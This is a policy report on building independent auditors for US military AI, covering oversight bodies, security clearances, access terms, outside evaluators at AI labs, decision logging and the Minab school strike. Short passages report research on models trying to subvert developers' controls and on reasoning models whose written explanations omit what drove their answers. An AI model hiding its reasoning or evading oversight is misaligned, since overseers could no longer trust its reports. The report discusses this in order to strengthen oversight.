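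By July Lee was reporting eight explicit denials in six months, some of which took away access that the board's staff had long had. The refusals prevented a review of electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The board was also refused unredacted reports from top officials and schedules of highly hazardous activities, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026). Lee called the problems the most significant in the board's history.

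The Energy Department had restricted the board's access before, in a 2018 order, and Congress responded by limiting the Secretary's power to refuse, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group that monitors the laboratory. The duty to report denials has again worked well to alert the public, which would probably not know about the Pantex review without it. But nobody has yet restored the board's access. A statute for an AI auditor would need a remedy for refusals and a rule allowing members to stay until their successors arrive.

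### Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Three allied countries have watchdogs for secret surveillance. All three watchdogs cover military intelligence, and their staff read classified files and inspect computer systems, though none was designed to examine targeting software.

In Britain the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the use of surveillance powers by the intelligence agencies, the Ministry of Defence and the police. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for a three-year term on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the country's most senior judges. Removing the commissioner requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except on narrow grounds such as bankruptcy. The commissioner depends on the Home Secretary for staff and money. The commissioner reports to the prime minister, who publishes the annual report and can leave out sensitive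 passages. The commissioner's judges must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect.

Judges are seldom experts in computing, so the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel. The commissioner chooses its members, who advise on how technology is changing surveillance and how the agencies could intrude less on privacy. An AI auditor led by lawyers or former officers would need a similar panel, although the UK panel only advises and does not inspect systems.

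The commissioner's power over warrants mattered in 2019, when MI5, the domestic security service, disclosed that it had poor control over intercepted data in one of its computer systems. Adrian Fulford, the commissioner at the time, sent in inspectors, concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully, and required extra assurance before approving its warrants. A tribunal later found that the unlawful handling went back to late 2014. Inspectors had not discovered the problem, even though they were entitled to examine the system. An AI auditor who relied on briefings from operators could miss faults in the same way.

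The Dutch committee, CTIVD, reviews both the civilian and the military intelligence service. The lower house of parliament proposes candidates, drawing on a list from three senior legal officials, and the government appoints members for six years. The committee's staff have direct access to the services' systems. Its reports are public, with secret annexes where necessary, and the responsible minister sends them to parliament with a response.

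In 2020 the committee found that the two services were unlawfully keeping large sets of hacked data, mostly about people who were of no interest to them. Ministers did not accept the finding, and the committee's review arm could not compel them to. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, lodged a complaint with the committee's complaints arm, whose decisions are binding. In June 2022, on nearly the same facts, the complaints arm ordered the services to destroy five datasets.

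Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has the broadest remit of the three. It can review national security and intelligence activity in any federal department, including the defence department, and has access to any information except cabinet secrets. The cabinet appoints its members for up to five years after the prime minister consults party leaders, and can dismiss them only for cause. In 2021 NSIRA published a review of how the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency, disclosed Canadians' identities to other departments. It found that 28% of the requests it examined lacked sufficient justification.

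NSIRA got that figure from a sample of actual requests, and a written policy would not have revealed it. But NSIRA has complained that the signals agency would not let reviewers search its systems directly. When the agency under review retrieves the records, reviewers cannot be sure they have seen everything. NSIRA's members also need clearances from the government whose work they review.

### JASON

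JASON is a group of about 70 scientists, mostly academics, who hold clearances and have advised the US government on defence technology since 1960. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2020) pointed out that an administration cannot fill the group with allies because its members choose their own colleagues. JASON's advice has sometimes changed policy. In 1995, its finding that very small nuclear tests were not essential for the United States helped persuade President Clinton to support a ban on all nuclear explosions.

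But JASON depends on the government for its contract. In 2019 Michael Griffin, then under secretary of defense for research and engineering, declined to renew it, and his office would not explain why. The agency that maintains nuclear warheads funded the group for a year. Members of Congress from both parties objected in a letter described in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019). Congress then passed a provision, *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), that told the Secretary of Defense to seek a lasting arrangement with JASON. The Secretary can end that arrangement only after sending the defence committees a report and waiting 180 days. Congress also moved responsibility for the contract to a different under secretary. The Department requested no money for JASON in the next budget, so the House added $3 million.

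Section 213 of the Senate defence bill would return JASON to the research and engineering office that dropped it. The 180-day rule would remain. Agencies that order a study must currently pay a share of the group's overheads. The bill would let the Department choose whether to arrange such payments with regular customers. The annual report to Congress on JASON's studies and spending would end after 2035. The transfer may partly formalise an existing arrangement, since HigherGov, a contracts database, lists that office as the buyer of a one-year order in March 2026 for managing JASON, worth up to $7.0 million.

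The government has trusted JASON's outside scientists with secrets for decades, but JASON isn't an auditor, because agencies choose its questions and most of its answers stay classified. Its scientists could design hard tests for a targeting model, but somebody else would need the authority to run those tests on the version in use.

### Proposals for a new body

The fullest published plan comes from Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union. In 2024, they proposed an oversight authority for all AI in national security systems, from domestic intelligence to autonomous weapons. Congress could create a new agency or expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes.

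The authority would examine AI systems from the first decision to use them through changes made after deployment. It could see training data, test results and the models themselves, and could subpoena developers' records through the attorney general. Each agency would name a senior official to notify the authority of existing and planned systems. If a system's benefits did not clearly outweigh its risks to privacy and civil rights, the authority could recommend that the agency stop using it. The authority would also have to press for its reports to be declassified.

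Patel and Toomey argued for full-time members and higher pay for technical staff because the privacy board had struggled without them. At the end of 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its chair was the only full-time member. Since its creation the board had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups.

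Their plan has two weaknesses for military AI. Its test for stopping a system concerns privacy and civil rights, so it poorly suits a model that misidentifies buildings abroad. The plan also doesn't address the removal of overseers, which soon became the privacy board's main problem. President Trump dismissed three of the board's members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams. A single member cannot issue reports for the board, as the dismissed member Travis LeBlanc explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. But a policy the board adopted in October 2024 let staff publish their own work as long as one member remained, according to Williams. A new auditing body should have that rule in its founding statute.

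Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, is less inclined to rely on one new institution. Her book *The Double Black Box* describes hard-to-understand AI operating inside agencies that outsiders cannot see into. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues for relying heavily on existing checks, including Congress, courts, agency lawyers and inspectors general, together with less traditional ones. She has also suggested treating the riskiest AI uses like covert action, which the president must approve and report to Congress. That would show who was responsible for a decision, but it would not give congressional committees anyone to test the system.

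Deeks also explains why existing overseers may struggle. She argues in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* that AI shifts power from agency lawyers to engineers, which makes legal compliance harder. Her argument supports adding engineers to existing oversight bodies as much as it supports creating a new one.

Members of the privacy board and of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence, made a smaller proposal. In The Hill's *Caution ahead*, they supported a temporary, government-chartered task force on AI and civil liberties. A task force could help design an auditor, but it would disband long before the Department had replaced its current models several times.

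### Four places to put the auditors

Strengthening the inspector general's office is the quickest option, since it already has cleared staff. Congress could fund a team of AI engineers there and limit the Secretary's power to stop audits of AI systems. But the president could still dismiss the inspector general, and the team would then work for the replacement.

**A unit in GAO.** The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. The president nominates a new head when a term ends, as the last one did in December 2025, but cannot dismiss the auditors. GAO's science and technology team, in place since 2019, could supply some of the engineers. The main obstacle is GAO's limited access to intelligence work. Congress would have to give the unit an explicit right to examine AI used for intelligence analysis, and an administration would probably resist.

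A new board could station inspectors at commands and require the Secretary to answer its recommendations, as the nuclear safety board does. It could also be large enough for the workload. The nuclear board has about 70 technical staff, and each examiner on a board of that size would still have to cover more than five of the Department's 378 counted AI uses.

The board's main weakness is the risk of vacancies. If it only investigated and advised, congressional leaders could fill some seats themselves, as they do for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. But under the Supreme Court's 1976 ruling in *Buckley v. Valeo*, their appointees could not exercise executive power, such as ordering the Department to switch off a system. Congress would therefore have to choose between filling some seats itself and giving the board binding powers.

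**A technical office for the committees.** Each chamber funds its own committees, so the new Congress could start hiring in January without the president's signature. The Senate Intelligence Committee did something similar in the late 1990s, when it brought in cleared outside scientists, who warned that the National Security Agency was falling behind changes in communications technology. The office would understand what members needed to know before a closed session. But it would have no right of its own to enter a command centre and would depend on the committee's willingness to issue subpoenas. A new chair could also dismiss its staff. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though its governing board was split evenly between the parties.

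The table applies the five questions to these options and to the existing watchdogs.

| Body | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who sets the budget | Who controls clearance and access | Reports directly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | President and Senate | President | Congress | Energy Department | Energy Secretary, Congress and the public |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Prime minister, on the advice of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | Parliament, with narrow exceptions | Home Secretary and Treasury | Government, under a legal duty to cooperate | Prime minister, then Parliament |
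| Dutch CTIVD | Government, from parliament's candidates | Government, on legal grounds | Parliament | Government vets staff, who can enter the services' systems | Ministers and parliament |
| Canada's NSIRA | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders | Cabinet, for cause | Parliament | Government, under a legal duty to share | Ministers, prime minister, then Parliament |
| JASON | Its own members | Its own members, but the Department can end the contract | Department and agencies ordering studies | Government | Agency that ordered the study |
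| Responsible AI Division | Department | Department | Department, within funds from Congress | Department | Chief AI officer |
| Operational test office | President and Senate | President | Congress, in the defence budget | Department | Secretary and Congress |
| Inspector general, with or without an AI team | President and Senate | President, with notice to Congress | Congress, in the defence budget | Department; Secretary can stop some audits | Secretary and Congress |
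| GAO, with or without an AI unit | President and Senate choose the head, who hires staff | Congress removes the head | Congress | Agencies, with wide limits on intelligence | Congress |
| New board on the privacy board's model | President and Senate | President, in practice | Congress | Agencies | President, Congress and the public |
| Committee technical office | Committee leaders | Committee leaders | Each chamber | Executive agencies vet staff; committee can subpoena records | Committee |

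A GAO unit looks like the best choice for AI in ordinary military operations, because it is the only one of the four options that combines established audit powers with protection from dismissal by the president. A small committee office would complement it by explaining the findings to members and noticing when GAO's requests are refused. For intelligence systems, the inspectors general may have to do most of the auditing until Congress changes GAO's access. A new board would have the deepest expertise, but the nuclear safety board's last two years are a strong argument against depending on the White House to fill seats.

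### Objections

Military officers may object that outsiders do not understand operations. An engineer who has never worked in a command centre could mistake a reasonable decision under pressure for carelessness, or overlook a shortcut that any targeting officer would recognise. This is a good reason to recruit former targeting officers and to station auditors with units long enough to learn the work, as the nuclear board does with its resident inspectors. Borrowing serving officers would be easier but riskier, because they would return to commanders who control their promotions.

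Another worry is divided command. If a commander had to satisfy both a superior and an auditor, nobody would be clearly in charge. This is a serious argument against letting auditors veto strikes, but a weaker one against auditors who examine last month's records and give no orders. Knowing that somebody will read the logs may still make an officer more cautious, and in a fast-moving battle caution can also get people killed. But commanders already work knowing that the Department investigates strikes afterward.

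The delay an audit causes depends on when it happens. If a developer replaced its model every six months and each new version had to wait six weeks for an outside audit, the military would be one version behind nearly a quarter of the time. Reviewing most systems after deployment would avoid this delay, and Congress could require outside audits before deployment only for AI that recommends targets. Later audits would still take operators' and engineers' time, so auditors should request samples rather than every record.

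The last objection is that more people would hold secrets. Fifty auditors would add about 0.001% to the roughly 4.2 million people who were eligible for access to classified information in 2019. The risk would grow by more than that, because auditors would see many programmes, while most cleared people see one small part of the system. An auditor would be a more valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service than an ordinary analyst. Dividing the programmes among teams would reduce the damage a single auditor could do, but make it harder to spot the same fault in two places.

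## Giving auditors clearances and access

An auditor hired without a clearance would probably wait six to nine months for access to top secret files, whichever body employed them. The Department of Defense would control much of that wait because its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is responsible for 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to DCSA (2025).

### From job offer to secure room

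Recruitment is the first difficulty. The government generally clears only US citizens, which rules out many of the AI researchers working in the United States, and private laboratories pay far more than public bodies. Delays in clearance also lose candidates, because an engineer with another offer is unlikely to wait. In September 2026 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

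The quickest auditors to recruit would be people who already hold clearances, such as computer scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Former staff of the operational test office are another source, because an agency can usually restore a clearance without a full new investigation if the person left less than two years ago. For those who left soon after Hegseth's May 2025 order, that period ends in mid-2027.

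Checks for conflicts of interest should come before the background investigation, because discovering a conflict afterwards wastes months. The law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and experienced AI engineers often own shares in a former employer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly states that outsiders who examine the company should hold no equity in it. Moving an engineer with OpenAI shares to audits of Google's models would not fully solve the problem, since the engineer could profit if Google's model failed. Selling the shares is a better solution, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

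The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check records and interview employers, neighbours and friends. In the next step, adjudication, an official weighs the results against national guidelines and decides whether to grant the clearance. For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that DCSA takes an average of 243 days to process a first top secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A secret clearance takes 197 days.

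The new auditor must still be admitted to compartments, which hold intelligence from particular sources or methods. Officials approve people for each compartment by name, as managers do for each special access programme, and some agencies also require a polygraph test. An unresolved security query can halt admission. The government now runs continuous automated checks on cleared people, and contractors complain that an open alert can block a move into a special access programme, with no deadline for resolving it.

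The auditor has to work in a secure room without a phone or personal laptop, and must leave any notes there. Security staff must approve any testing software before it goes onto the network. The auditing body should submit its software in its first week, while most of its staff are still waiting for clearances.

### A team of twelve

Official vetting times depend on which people the government counts. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting, covers the whole executive branch. Cases in its high-risk category, which includes top secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from start to finish in early 2026, down from 220 the previous summer but still above the target of 75.

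That average covers only the fastest 90% of cases, while DCSA's 243 days covers all of its contractor cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that the government-wide figure also includes a very large number of military recruits. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant reliability problems in the underlying data, so neither number is precise.

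Suppose an auditing body hires twelve people on Monday 7 December 2026. The dates below assume that admission to compartments and special access programmes takes six weeks, because the government publishes no average.

| Starting point | Clearance decision | Start of top secret audit work |
|---|---|---|
| Already cleared, moving within the Department (up to 2 days) | 9 December 2026 | 20 January 2027 |
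| New applicant at the government-wide average (148 days) | 4 May 2027 | 15 June 2027 |
| New applicant at the contractor average (243 days) | 7 August 2027 | 18 September 2027 |

Twelve newcomers could therefore expect to begin between June and September 2027, though the last would probably arrive later. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being among the slowest tenth of cases, there is a 72% chance that at least one will be. Waiting for the whole team would be a mistake. If four already held suitable clearances, they could begin a small audit in late January, and the others could join as their cases finished.

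The two-day transfer figure is a best case because it comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which measures moves only within the Department. A scientist coming from an Energy Department laboratory, or joining GAO, might wait longer.

Agencies can also let people start work before their full investigation ends. In high-risk cases, agencies took an average of 24 days in spring 2026 to decide whether to allow this. The council estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting can start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Permission to start work doesn't by itself give access to classified information, so the eight uncleared auditors could spend their first months testing commercial versions of the models and reading unclassified contracts.

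An interim clearance would let auditors do some classified work, but it normally excludes compartmented material. The government has made exceptions when it wanted people in place quickly. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim top secret access, including compartmented material, for up to six months, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Auditors who got such access on 31 December would lose it about five weeks before the average contractor's clearance case finished. Interim access for auditors should last until the final decision on their clearance.

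If the auditors work for a nonprofit or a company, that organisation needs its own facility clearance. DCSA aims to vet 90% of organisations within 14 days of receiving a complete application, but Anthropic waited far longer.

### Losing a clearance

The president and the agency that granted a clearance can both take it away. The courts' reluctance to intervene goes back to *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine refit base, and dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not judge whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* explains that the Court saw such decisions as predictions about who might compromise secrets, and found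 that Congress had not clearly authorised the board to review them.

Lower courts have applied the ruling broadly. In 2022 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, extended it to a psychological assessment that the CIA said was not a clearance decision. An auditor who sued over being kept out of a compartment would probably lose too. Kelli-Ann Reilly, an FBI financial analyst for 26 years, said in a complaint that the bureau suspended her clearance after she told a supervisor that the 2020 election might be overturned through lawful court proceedings. In June 2026 Kyle Dudek, a federal judge in Florida, called her allegations "profoundly troubling" but held that he had no jurisdiction (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used*, 2026).

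One recent plaintiff, Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, has done better. Trump revoked his clearance by executive order in March 2025, and a judge restored it that December. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* describes the government's appeal, in which Zaid's lawyer argued that Zaid had received no notice, investigation or individual review. In May 2026, a government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that courts could not review a clearance revocation even if the president's reason were race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, as Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*.

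Seniority offers little protection against losing a clearance. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in August that he would sue to get his back, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

A right to a fair process has a better chance in court than a right to a clearance, because judges are more willing to make agencies follow procedures. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit required the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers appeal their dismissals, which followed their assignments to diversity and accessibility work. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reported that the panel was split, and the government has since asked the full court to reconsider.

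Congress could write such a process for auditors. Officials who suspended an auditor's clearance or refused access to a programme would have to send written reasons within, say, ten days to the auditor, the head of the auditing body, and the armed services and intelligence committees. The auditor could then appeal to a panel outside the Department, perhaps three retired judges with clearances. *Egan* rested partly on the lack of a clear instruction from Congress, so the law should expressly give the panel power to overturn the decision. A president might still argue that the Constitution reserves clearance decisions to the executive, and the courts might agree. The requirement to notify Congress would be harder to challenge, because it would leave those decisions with the executive.

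Security officials would reasonably object that an appeal could leave a spy in place for months. They should be able to suspend access the same day if they have specific evidence, and explain afterwards. The auditing body should also clear two or three more people than it needs, so that one suspension doesn't stop an audit.

### What auditors need to see

As the nuclear safety board found, a general right of access is not enough. A law for AI auditors should name the items they can demand, so that a refusal is harder to disguise as a disagreement about scope. It should also require the Secretary to sign any refusal.

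| Item | Who holds it | Likely reason for refusal | Workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model version | Department and its cloud provider | Stolen model files; interference with operations | Auditors use it in place and record a digital fingerprint of the version, without copying files |
| Test copy of the model | Department, cloud provider or developer | Developer's trade secrets; cost of computers | The copy runs in a separate part of the same classified cloud |
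| Configuration and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) | Prime contractor and military unit | Contractor's trade secrets; clues to operations | Auditors read them on site and keep commercial details out of reports |
| Logs of prompts and answers | Department | Current operations; other agencies' intelligence | Auditors choose a sample after the operation ends, with the most sensitive passages masked |
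| Operators | Commanders | Time away from duty; exposure of plans | Short private interviews after a shift, without a supervisor |
| Incident files | Units, investigators and lawyers | Open criminal or disciplinary cases | Technical records first, witness statements once the case closes |
| Contracts | Contracting offices and suppliers | Prices and business terms | Auditors see the whole contract but do not publish prices |

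Access to the logs will probably cause the most disputes. One prompt to a targeting system could contain a National Security Agency intercept, an ally's satellite image and a commander's plan. Agencies often mark intelligence so that nobody can share it without the producing agency's consent. The Department could then truthfully say it had no right to release the log. For American intelligence, Congress could give auditors the same access as the operators they are examining. Allied material would need the ally's agreement, and until the ally agreed, auditors could receive the log with a short description in place of that material.

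A test copy is worth its cost because nobody should test a live targeting system with trick questions during a war. The Department's contracts would have to let auditors use such copies, including copies of versions the Department had already replaced. A developer whose contract did not mention audits could object, and renegotiating might take longer than getting the auditors security clearances.

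### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work among their staff, which gives some evidence about which access terms are workable. The main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

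On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, although Anthropic can approve access to details of the design, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The six also cannot share what they learn with their METR colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can criticise a redaction in public without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights, and those on the lowest tier need approval to publish.

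An earlier METR project at Anthropic, separate from this arrangement, shows how much evidence a company can withhold even when it allows the conclusions to be published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe the kinds of evidence involved. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

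METR could also disagree with the company that gave it access. After reading the private version of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The terms differ:

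- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two have a preliminary agreement on a broader study of monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
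- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat system and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also criticised the terms. An auditor of military AI should choose its own subjects, since an agreed scope can leave out the most important question.

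### Limits of the company model

A military auditor could copy several of these terms. Public explanations of gaps in access would help readers judge how far to trust a report. Keeping knowledge within the team is ordinary need-to-know practice. A ban on removing text merely because it is unfavourable would be equally useful.

Customer data is the largest difference. Anthropic's outside evaluators can do useful work without it because they study how the company builds and controls its models. On a classified network, the customer's prompts are the main evidence of how an AI system is used, so an audit without them would miss most targeting mistakes.

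The auditors would also no longer be able to threaten publicity. METR can complain publicly about a redaction, and the worst consequence of an error is probably a lawsuit or the end of its access. A military auditor who described the wrong thing could go to prison, and even the existence of some special access programmes is secret. The auditor would instead have to take complaints to members of Congress in closed session.

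Interviews would be harder too. A software engineer who speaks frankly to METR may fear losing their job, but a sergeant also has to obey the officer whose decisions the auditors are examining. If the Department had to confirm every statement before auditors could use it, as OpenAI does with some of Apollo's material, commanders would learn who had talked. Auditors should be able to use an operator's account without the Department's confirmation and check it against the logs.

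With public funding, AI companies would no longer pay their own evaluators, a problem they have not solved themselves. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better.

### Publishing and later jobs

People admitted to compartments sign a lifelong agreement to submit related writing for government review before publishing it. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), allowing the government to take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review. An auditor of the Department would normally send a draft to the Department's own review office, where officials could delay an embarrassing report without formally refusing it.

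Congress could give the reviewers 30 days to review official audit reports and allow them to remove only classified information, with a written reason for each cut. The committees would receive the full text at the start, so a delay in public release would not delay oversight. The same deadline should apply to reviews of articles and books by former auditors, because a reviewer could otherwise block publication by never replying.

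Auditors may also go easy on a company they hope to join. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific matter they handled, but it usually lets them take a job there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for its assessors. Congress could similarly make departing auditors wait six months before working for any supplier they had examined in the previous two years.

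Such a ban would put off some engineers, especially those who planned to return to industry, so the government should pay departing auditors while it lasts. If three of twelve auditors earning $200,000 left each year, paying each of them for six months would cost $300,000 a year.

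## Conducting an audit: records, samples and tests

An auditor with full access to a system can still learn nothing about a decision that nobody recorded. Suppose an officer approved a target at 03:12 one night in March. To reconstruct that approval months later, an auditor would need:

- the model and its exact version
- its settings, including the system prompt and how much randomness the software allowed in the answers
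- the input
- the data the system retrieved while it worked
- the output, as it appeared on the screen
- the time of each step
- the operator
- what the operator did: accepted, edited, rejected or asked again
- the result, which here means what the missile hit

The retrieved data are the easiest to lose. Current systems look things up in databases and image archives, and those databases change. If someone corrects a site's entry in April and the log holds only a link to it, the auditor will open the corrected entry and wrongly conclude that the officer saw it in March. The log should therefore keep a copy of any retrieved text. Images take up more space, so the log could keep an identifier and a digital fingerprint for each one, provided the archive keeps the image. If the system is an AI agent, which carries out several steps without a person prompting each one, the log also needs to record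 every search it ran and every command it gave.

### What the bills would make the Department keep

Four proposals before Congress deal with these records, and none of them lists all nine items.

| Proposal | AI it covers | Records it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill, section 3 | "High-consequence" uses, including target recommendation and cyber operations | Logs and records good enough for oversight, investigation and after-action review | No list of contents and no retention period |
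| Kelly bill, section 3 | Systems involved in the use of force | Records relating to targeting decisions | Little guidance on what to keep |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Autonomous weapons, and AI that helps to validate, acquire or engage a target | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | Applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on force | "Auditability" and "traceability" | The Department would define both terms |

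Senator Gillibrand's proposed *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also require the Department to document each system's intended missions, known limitations and failure modes before deployment. An auditor needs that document as much as the logs, because it sets the standard for judging how people used the system. Just Security found that all the proposals give little guidance on what information is needed to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision.

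The U.S. Senate defence bill has the most useful wording because it names the operator's actions as well as the data. Its demand for "decision logic" suits software that ranks targets by a formula, where the logic is the formula and the score. A large language model has no such formula. It can write an explanation, but the explanation may omit what led to the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Auditors should keep such explanations but rely more on replaying the case.

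The Senate section may also miss software that only ranks sites by priority before anyone validates them, because it covers AI that supports validating a target, deciding to engage it and the steps that follow. One of its exceptions is for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A Department lawyer might argue that this exempts planning software like Maven, although another clause expressly includes AI used in lethal targeting.

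The House version names "target development" and operational planning. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Department a year to write the policy. It would also create a registry of AI systems with their version history, which would supply the first item on the list above. But the registry would cover only platforms shared across the Department, so it might not include a model used inside a single targeting programme.

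Negotiators could combine the House's coverage with the Senate's list of records, then add the model version, the settings and a retention period of at least five years. With a short period, logs could be deleted before the investigation of a serious case ends. If the Department deleted logs after 90 days, for example, it would have lost those from the first day of the Iran war by the end of May, while it was still investigating that day's worst mistake.

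### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Within days, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

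The fullest account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and years earlier the U.S. military had recorded the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. At least one intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and logged comments on them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

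Staff fed the uncorrected record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated information, though nobody has explained why. Palantir told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

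Nothing published so far shows that an AI output caused the strike. People working by hand could have chosen the same building from the same faulty record. The officials also blamed haste, gaps in the information and Hegseth's cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. The officials cited overreliance on AI too, but staff can rely too much on software that works as intended. The records in the table below could show what part, if any, the software played.

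| Question | Records needed | What the answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Was the site on a strike list before staff put it into Maven? | Dated copies of earlier lists | If so, the software did not originate the target |
| Did Maven recommend the site, or only display it? | Ranked output, scores and software version | A high rank would show that AI output reached the planners |
| Would a correct site record have changed the ranking? | Replay on a test copy with the school marked as a school | If the site drops off the list, the fault lies mainly in the data |
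| Did a language model describe or summarise the site? | Prompts, answers and retrieved documents | An error in the summary that is absent from the documents would be the model's |
| Did reviewers see how old the information was? | Screen contents and image dates | If the screen hid the dates, its design contributed |
| What did each reviewer do, and for how long? | Operators' actions and times | Very short reviews would suggest that people were not checking |
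| Could the 2019 remarks have reached anyone? | List of Maven's data feeds, and the log of the unconnected system | If no feed existed, neither the software nor its users could have seen them |

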